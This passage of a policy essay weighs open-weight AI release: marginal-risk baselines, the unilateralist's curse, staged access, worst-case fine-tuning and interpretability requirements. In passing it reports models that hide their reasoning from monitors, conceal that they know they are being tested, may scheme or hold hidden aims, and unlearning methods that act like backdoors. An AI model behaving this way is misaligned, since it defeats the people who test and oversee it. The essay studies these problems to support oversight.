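The result also depends on whether each model's refusals have been removed. If DeepSeek tested its new model with refusals intact against a rival whose refusals hobbyists had already removed, the new model would look weaker than it is and might be placed in L1. Turning off the filters on DeepSeek's servers wouldn't solve this, because the refusals are in the weights. For a fair comparison, DeepSeek would need to fine-tune both models to comply, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

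### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in the summer of 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July, explains the decision (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" to what existing open-weight models already posed. By leaving hosted models out of this baseline, the company avoided treating them as equivalent to published ones.

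The company tested the models in three ways. Its own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The staff also tried a broad set of harmful requests, including tasks in which the models used other software. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

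Four outside organisations got access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested.

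Finally, Thinking Machines Lab ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. A marginal comparison needs this step because attackers will compare what they can make from each model, and two models that behave alike on release may respond very differently to further training. The company concluded from all these tests that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

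But the company called it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still make a harmful ability easier to use. So the company also considered whether Inkling would do this through its handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility.

A model could qualify as L1 under DeepSeek's system and still pose this kind of risk. Few people own a computer that can run the full version of GLM-5.3. Suppose another developer made a model that hacked almost as well and ran on a laptop. It would count as L1 because it scored below the strongest open-weight model, yet it would give many more people most of that ability. DeepSeek's standard evaluation might catch the problem, but the L1 label would not indicate it.

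Calling a condition "important" is also weaker than calling it "necessary". If advancing a dangerous capability always ruled out publication, nobody could publish the best open model in a risky field, however good its safeguards or society's defences. Thinking Machines Lab instead proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports. It also thinks a model held back today could become safe to publish later as defences improve, which makes marginal risk depend on the date as well as the model.

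### An equal ability to hack says nothing about aims

Comparing a release with models already available works best for judging the risk of misuse. If two models are equally good at writing code that exploits a flaw, an attacker who has one gains little from the other. The comparison is less useful for judging how a model itself behaves, because two models with the same score on a hacking test may differ in whether they report their own work honestly.

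Suppose a bank picks the newer model to check payments, and a flaw makes the model approve fraudulent ones. An equally capable model already on Hugging Face doesn't make the bank any safer. The existing model matters only if the bank would otherwise have used it and it was about as flawed, and nobody knows how the flaws compare without examining both models.

DeepSeek seems to recognise part of this. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company distinguishes models that can deceive people from those that are also inclined to. Yet it assigns levels in the loss-of-control domain by comparing capabilities, so a model more inclined to deceive than any rival could still be L1 if it was less capable.

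When an equivalent model is already public, the marginal risk argument can justify less worst-case testing for misuse. It is a much weaker reason for a developer to skip finding out how its own model behaves, or to skip mechanistic work that would show whether the model had hidden aims.

### Many small steps

Suppose the models anyone can download create some monthly risk of a serious cyberattack, and a developer publishes a new one that raises this risk by 10%. The developer correctly calls the increase small. The next developer compares its model with this higher baseline and also adds 10%. If this happens once a month, the risk roughly triples in a year and is almost ten times as high after two years.

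Every developer's assessment was accurate, but each 10% increase was larger than the last because the total had grown. The 24th release alone added about nine-tenths of the original risk. A rule based only on the latest percentage increase can't distinguish that release from the first.

Developers could instead use a fixed baseline, such as the risk from all models available on a particular date. If they agreed that the total must never exceed twice the original risk, the eighth release in this example would break the limit. Any limit on total risk has to block some developer's release, even if, as here, that release adds hardly more risk than the one before it.

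A fixed baseline needs adjusting when circumstances change. If by 2028 companies have patched most of the software that a 2026 model could break into, a similar model would be less dangerous, and a limit on hacking ability alone would be too strict. The limit should apply to expected harm, although that is much harder to measure than a benchmark score.

DeepSeek's policy partly does this. For each hazard, the company says it will record the severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contribution. Its red lines also set a limit that stays fixed when a rival publishes something. However, the red-line analysis begins only at L2. An L1 model can't raise the level of the strongest open model, but it can add to the total risk by being cheaper or easier to use.

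### The least cautious developer sets the baseline

The baseline also depends on who publishes. Suppose that on a hacking test the best open model scores 50, the best closed model scores 80, and an unreleased DeepSeek model scores 70. DeepSeek's model is L2, so the company needs a red-line analysis and its committee's approval. If a rival with no safety policy then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and needs only the standard evaluation.

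Nobody has learned anything more about DeepSeek's model in the meantime. The level of understanding required before release fell because a less careful company published its model first. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that the damage was already done, but the rival may have justified its own release the same way, by pointing to whichever model led at the time.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people can each independently take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best overall, but each has an imperfect estimate of whether the action is good. If everyone follows their own estimate, the action happens if even the most optimistic person alone thinks it worthwhile. That person is the most likely to have overestimated its value, so the group acts too often.

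Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because one developer can do it alone and the others can't reverse it. Suppose several developers have models of similar ability, all too dangerous to publish, and each independently has some chance of wrongly judging its own model safe.

| Developers able to publish | At least one publishes, if each has a 5% chance of error | At least one publishes, if each has a 10% chance of error |
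|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% |

If each of ten fairly careful developers is wrong one time in ten, they are more likely than not to produce a bad release. If publication required six of the ten to agree, the chance of a bad release would be about 0.015%.

These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic. Developers read the same research, use many of the same benchmarks and face similar commercial pressure, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens the curse, because ten developers who always agreed would go wrong no more often than one. It also makes a vote less useful. Commercial motives, which Bostrom and colleagues set aside, push developers to publish even when they have doubts.

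Their remedy is for each person to give some weight to what the others think, or to follow a procedure that the group accepts. A developer about to publish the most capable open model in some dangerous field could ask why others with similar models haven't. They may just earn more by selling access, in which case their restraint is poor evidence of danger. If several of them examined the same risk and decided against publishing, that is a much better reason to stop.

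Judging each release against the models already available makes the unilateralist's curse worse in one respect. Bostrom and colleagues consider a single action, but models keep improving, and each mistaken release becomes part of the baseline for the next decision. The first developer to release a model at a given level of capability should therefore count both the harm that model does and the later releases it will help to justify.

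### What one developer's restraint achieves

A strong reply to all this is that once an equivalent model is public, a developer that withholds its own gives up the benefits of release and prevents hardly any misuse, because withholding can't undo the first release. The developer may also lose customers to the less careful company. I think this reply is correct when the flaw is only a dangerous capability.

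 It is weaker when the equivalent model doesn't exist yet and the developer only expects somebody to publish one soon.

How soon an open model gains a dangerous ability depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, an open model, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Thinking Machines Lab uses this example to explain its caution. If the gap stayed the same, an open model would match that ability between August and November. The estimate covers only one model and one field, and the gap in biology could be quite different.

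Suppose a developer has an open model that matches the best closed models, and other open developers will need another four to seven months to catch up. In the earlier pathogen example, a published model caused an expected 200 units of harm a month against 1 unit of benefit. Withholding such a model for those four to seven months would prevent 800 to 1,400 units of harm and lose 4 to 7 units of benefit. Withholding the model is worthwhile if the chance that it has this flaw is above 0.5%.

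If a rival were only two weeks behind, restraint would prevent 100 units of harm and forgo half a unit of benefit. The threshold would still be 0.5%, because a shorter lead reduces both amounts in the same proportion, at least for society. The developer may lose more, since customers who leave during those two weeks might not come back.

The relevant lead is the time until another developer would publish a similar model. This can be much shorter than the gap between open and closed models, and it depends on what other developers decide. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If most of the companies that could publish a dangerous model hold back, each one's restraint delays its availability for longer, but a single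 company that publishes can also shorten the delay by more.

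## Setting requirements for each stage

DeepSeek's three levels bind only DeepSeek. Concordia AI and Z.ai have jointly proposed requirements that any developer could adopt, and so has the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Both proposals set stricter conditions for publishing the weights of powerful models than for hosting them, as premise 6 suggests. Neither group wants to restrict the thousands of weaker open models.

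### Lower thresholds and three zones

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best in the world. It uses red lines, as DeepSeek does, and adds yellow lines, which are early warnings that a developer should strengthen its precautions.

An open-weight model reaches these lines at a lower capability than a hosted one. A company that hosts a model can reduce some of the risk with filters, monitoring and account bans, so it can assess the whole service as customers will use it. Downloaded weights come without those protections, so the developer has to assess the most dangerous thing a well-resourced group could make from them. For instance, a hosted model might need extra precautions once it could carry out eight of the ten steps in a cyberattack, while an open-weight model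 might need them once it could carry out five. These numbers are invented because Concordia AI and Z.ai don't propose any.

Instead, they ask developers to weigh four things together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible without its safeguards, and how well society could cope. The last can change even if the model doesn't. If companies that make DNA to order began checking every order for dangerous sequences, a model that was too risky to publish in 2026 might be acceptable in 2028. This is sensible, but a developer that wants to publish could easily persuade itself that society will cope.

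The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned derivatives, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer chooses a narrower or slower route, such as an API or a download for approved users. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, the developer can no longer suspend the release, so hosting sites and the businesses that use the model have to respond.

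A developer can't show that a model belongs in the green zone without making dangerous derivatives and testing them. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore consider worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open-weight release. They also want testers to try merging, compressing and editing the model. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after any important change, including a change in how it releases the model. For example, a model that passed as a hosted service would need new tests before its weights are published.

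Some of this work starts before training, when the developer should estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger, so a developer planning a much larger model can't assume that the gap it measured on an earlier one still applies.

These rules do not require mechanistic understanding. Auditors must have full access to the weights and internal activity, but nobody has to be able to explain what they see. This is partly because Concordia AI and Z.ai leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse. They see no substantial evidence that publishing increases this risk compared with hosting. That conclusion seems hasty, because a developer can switch off a hosted model after its first serious misbehaviour, but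 nobody can switch off every published copy.

They ask developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before answering, and whether monitors inspect all of that reasoning or only the final answer. They worry that a model could form a harmful plan while its answers look compliant.

The rules leave a lot of discretion, as Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 shows. The framework cites its release as an example of choosing the right channel and states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But the framework doesn't give the model's zone, and Z.ai's page for the model has no safety results from which a reader could infer it.

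### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, written by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Centre, puts the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively reduce its risks. The paper predicts that open access will remain appropriate for most systems.

A frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly help science could go into a verified-access programme, in which only credentialed researchers can download the weights. This would follow the practice in medical research, where UK Biobank, for example, gives sensitive health data to approved scientists who meet its security standards. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without downloading the weights. If no channel is safe, the developer doesn't release the model.

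One weakness is that this lets some of the riskiest models leave the developer's computers. A single recipient could then make the release permanent by leaking the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Sandboxes would be better for models above the threshold, and verified downloads would suit models just below it.

The Centre doesn't specify the threshold, but wants national AI safety institutes to set thresholds and testing methods with help from specialists. It also suggests that developers could present a safety case, a structured argument that connects precise safety claims to the evidence for them.

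Specialists may not agree, though. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that they could not create a pandemic pathogen by themselves. RAND studied general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Both thought an attacker would still need considerable expertise, but a threshold based on the first report would probably be looser than one based on the second.

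In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel use gpt-oss to argue for a common standard. They consider it sensible that OpenAI attacked its own model before publishing it, but OpenAI judged the results under an internal framework, against a moving baseline and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability and presented no comparable tests. A common standard would have applied to all three companies.

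The Centre doesn't require mechanistic understanding either. It mentions interpretability tools in its proposal only as something for funders to support. Both proposals rely on evaluations, safeguards and controlled access, probably because developers can provide these now.

### A table of stages

The table below bases the requirements for each stage on how long withdrawal takes, how likely the weights are to leak, and how freely people can alter them, which neither proposal does. It combines the arguments so far as an illustration, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. It assumes a model that might be able to do serious harm. Each stage also requires the evidence listed for the stages above it.

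| Stage | Time to withdraw | Chance that the weights leak | Freedom to modify | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Hours | Depends on security | Staff only | Early behavioural tests; evidence that security would stop the likely thieves |
| Vetted testers (hosted) | Hours | About the same | Usually none | Behavioural tests without guardrails; a first round of worst-case fine-tuning |
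| Monitored API | Hours to days | The same, but over a longer period | Prompts only | Results from the vetted testers; internal evidence if the model will have a lot of authority |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Hours to days | The same | Whatever the service allows | Attacks using the service's own training methods |
| Gated download | Never completely | High if there are many recipients | Complete for each recipient | Nearly the same as for open weights |
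| Open weights | Never | Certain | Complete for everyone | Worst-case fine-tuning by outside teams with a stated budget; an estimate of what it would cost to restore each dangerous ability; internal evidence on whether missing abilities are really missing |

The withdrawal times don't include detection time, which can be much longer.

Worst-case fine-tuning appears early in the table, before any customer has the model, because a thief could fine-tune stolen weights even if the developer only offers a hosted service. A developer with very good security could reasonably do less of this work before opening its API and more before publishing the weights.

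Internal evidence also appears before the last row, because a model that behaves well until people trust it could do sudden damage even while it is hosted. The developer of a chatbot that suggests recipes can skip this evidence.

### Three hard cases

An open-weight model does not always need more evidence than a hosted one, even though the table lists the stages from most to least reversible. Under the expected-value model, a deployment needs more evidence when its break-even chance is lower.

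The first case is a weak model with open weights that drafts routine emails. A flaw in it would do 2 units of harm a month, compared with a benefit of 1 unit.

The next case is a frontier model hosted with poor security. It may have the flaw from the earlier pathogen example, which does an expected 200 units of harm for each month the model is available. The developer would find the flaw and withdraw the model after half a month, but there is a 20% chance that the weights leak and stay in use for 36 months. A flawed model would therefore stay in use for an average of 7.6 months.

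The last case is an equally capable open-weight model whose developer filtered hazardous biology material out of the training data from the start. Attackers would have to pay for further training to add that knowledge, which deters some of them.

| Case | Bar if only reversibility counts | Break-even chance of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, open weights | Highest | 50% |
| Frontier model, hosted with poor security | Lowest | 2.3% |
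| Strong open model, hazardous data filtered out | Highest | 5% if filtering deters groups behind nine-tenths of the risk; 1% if it deters half |

At a 1% chance of a flaw, a perfect test would be worth about 15 units for the hosted frontier model, 42 times the 0.36 units it would be worth for the email model. These break-even figures put the hosted frontier model ahead of the email model for testing, whereas ranking by reversibility alone would put the email model first and the hosted frontier model last.

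Better security would help the hosted model more than most tests could. Reducing the chance of a leak from 20% to 1% raises the hosted model's break-even chance from 2.3% to about 17%. A regulator that considered only whether a model was hosted or open would miss this difference.

Which of the two strong models needs more assurance depends on how well the filtering worked. If filtering cuts the risk by nine-tenths, the open model needs less assurance than the poorly secured hosted one, but if it cuts the risk by only half, the open model needs more. To claim the 5% threshold, the developer has to show how much restoring the knowledge would cost and who could afford it, not just report that it filtered the data. Filtering biology data also doesn't address the model's hacking ability or its honesty, so those need separate assessments.

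A better procedure is to ask first how much harm someone could do with the weights and no guardrails. If they could do very little, ordinary behavioural tests are enough at every stage, including publication. If they could do a great deal, the stage of release determines how sure the developer must be that the danger is absent.

### Requiring near-complete mechanistic understanding

People disagree most about what a developer should have to show before publishing the weights of a powerful model. The strictest requirement would be near-complete mechanistic understanding, meaning that researchers could explain which computations produce the model's behaviour, including behaviour no test has yet revealed.

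Weaker behavioural evidence strengthens this position. Developers currently learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, testers who read its outputs will catch fewer problems.

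A developer that hosts a model can compensate for a missing explanation by monitoring the model's internal activity, but it can't monitor downloaded copies. Anyone who takes seriously the possibility that a model has hidden aims therefore has a good reason to want the explanation before the weights are released.

No frontier model meets this requirement. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, it now prioritises research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete explanation has proved difficult. The team also doesn't consider its newer tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

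Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand a network by studying its neurons directly. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that understanding a network therefore requires first training another model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle them. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. Preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B by Cammarata's team at the interpretability company Goodfire suggest that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found just 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

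If these estimates are right, near-complete understanding may be much closer than it looked. But Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. The LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to developers' models whose architectures aren't public. This matters less for open-weight releases, because the developer has the architecture and can run the analysis before publishing the weights.

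Someone could also know each neuron's job without knowing how the neurons together produce a decision, just as a clerk might know what every department in a company does but not why the company is about to sue a supplier. And in a model with a million neurons, the 2% to 4% that nobody understands amounts to 20,000 to 40,000 neurons.

Even complete understanding of the original model wouldn't limit what other people could train into it. The requirement would therefore be most useful for catching flaws already in the published model, such as hidden aims. The same reason probably also supports applying the requirement before a hosted model gets control of something important.

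Partial understanding is a more realistic requirement, and developers have started to use it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of models trained together. The first turns another model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured much of that activity.

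Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before deployment and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which affects how far a clean test result can be trusted. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the text can't be taken at face value, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. They also released trained versions for popular open models, which other developers can use as a starting point.

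A rule could therefore require developers to answer a few specific questions about a model's internals, such as whether the model recognises tests and whether it represents a statement as false while asserting it. Developers could try to comply now, although they couldn't yet guarantee their answers.

### Requiring the absence of dangerous capability

A second position would let developers publish a powerful model once they had shown that it lacked a small number of dangerous capabilities. Researchers wouldn't need to understand how the model writes poetry or why it uses some words more than others, as long as nobody could turn it into a competent assistant for making pathogens.

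Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has taken a similar position. He denied critics' accusations that the company supported a ban on open weights, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, reports in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). Anthropic sells hosted models and would lose little from restrictions on open-weight ones, but this doesn't make the position wrong.

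The main advantage is that the evidence covers derivatives. If outside teams with large budgets try to restore a capability and fail, their failure is some evidence of what other people could do with the same weights. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a developer can do this kind of testing before a release.

It is hard to show that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because a model that scores badly on tests may still contain it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They compared individual neurons before and after this training to see how each method lowered the models' test scores and whether the knowledge remained. Most methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, in which a trigger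 in the input switches the model's behaviour.

If evidence from a model's neurons shows that the facts are still present, a developer can't claim to have removed them, even if the model fails every question about them. Finding no sign of the facts is much weaker evidence that they are gone. A developer that relied on unlearning would therefore often fail this requirement, while one that filtered its data from the beginning would be more likely to pass.

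The requirement is also much easier to meet in biology than in hacking. Hacking is so close to ordinary programming that Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect. Strictly requiring that models lack hacking ability could stop developers from publishing any model that is very good at programming.

For hacking, regulators might instead set a maximum level of ability and raise it as companies patch their software. They would then be judging how much danger is acceptable rather than requiring the ability to be absent.

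A model can lack a capability and still be dishonest, so the narrower internal evidence remains useful even when the worst-case tests go well.

### Presuming that developers may publish

Buytaert would let developers publish by default. A government could block a release only with clear evidence that publication would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or something comparably systemic, so fraud and ordinary product failures wouldn't count.

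Buytaert would still regulate AI, but would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A hosting site can check files and display where a model came from, and a company that builds a product decides what the model can access and when a person must approve its actions. If an AI agent deletes a newspaper's archive, for example, the people who gave it permission to delete articles could have prevented the loss by withholding that permission, which the model's developer could not have done.

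Over a decade ago, Buytaert argued for a software equivalent of the US drug regulator. Buytaert now thinks cars are a better comparison, because governments set safety standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and drivers need a licence. The comparison fails on the point that matters most for open weights, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights the way a carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes.

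The best argument for this presumption is that withholding weights deprives defenders of a tool they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that such a tool can help defenders respond to attacks faster and rely less on a few closed providers. A security team with a downloaded model could have kept working when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5.

Strict requirements could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If the required tests cost $5 million, a developer that spends $500 million on training can easily afford them, but a university that spends $2 million can't afford to publish its model. Buytaert worries that rules only the largest companies can meet would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights.

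Open-weight release affects political power as well as market power. A ministry of health that has a model's weights can adapt the model to a language that no large American or Chinese company considers worth serving, and can keep using it if relations with the supplier's government break down. If only a few companies hold powerful models, those companies and their governments decide who may use the models and on what terms.

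Nobody has a good estimate of how much these benefits are worth. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and turned to related research, including a 2021 European Commission study that estimated that open source benefits the EU economy by €65 billion to €95 billion a year. That estimate covers much more than open-weight models. Most of the benefits would remain if developers withheld only the few most dangerous models, though those may be the models defenders most want.

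Larger benefits would justify more risk, but not unlimited risk. In the pathogen example, publication is worthwhile only if the chance of the flaw is below 0.5%. If the model were ten times as valuable to the public, the threshold would rise to 5%.

This is the main problem with requiring a government to have clear evidence of danger. Tests that left a 10% chance that a model could help someone cause a pandemic wouldn't be clear evidence, but that chance is twenty times the original threshold and double the more generous one. By the time the evidence was clear, the weights might have been public for a year. Buytaert accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed the catastrophic threshold, but expected one to eventually.

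The second condition can also fail when several governments apply it separately. If ten governments each decline to block a different dangerous model because people could get a similar one elsewhere, developers will publish all ten. Each government might be right that a similar model was available, but an agreement to block all ten would have reduced the danger.

The presumption works much better for models well below the frontier, where there is little chance of catastrophe and the costs of regulation can easily exceed the benefits. When a model approaches a yellow line in some field, the burden should move to the developer, which has the weights, the training records and the best opportunity to test the model before anyone else can alter it.

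Small developers would still find the worst-case tests expensive. Governments could have public institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, run the tests for developers that can't afford them. A university would then have to meet the same standard as a large company while paying less for testing.
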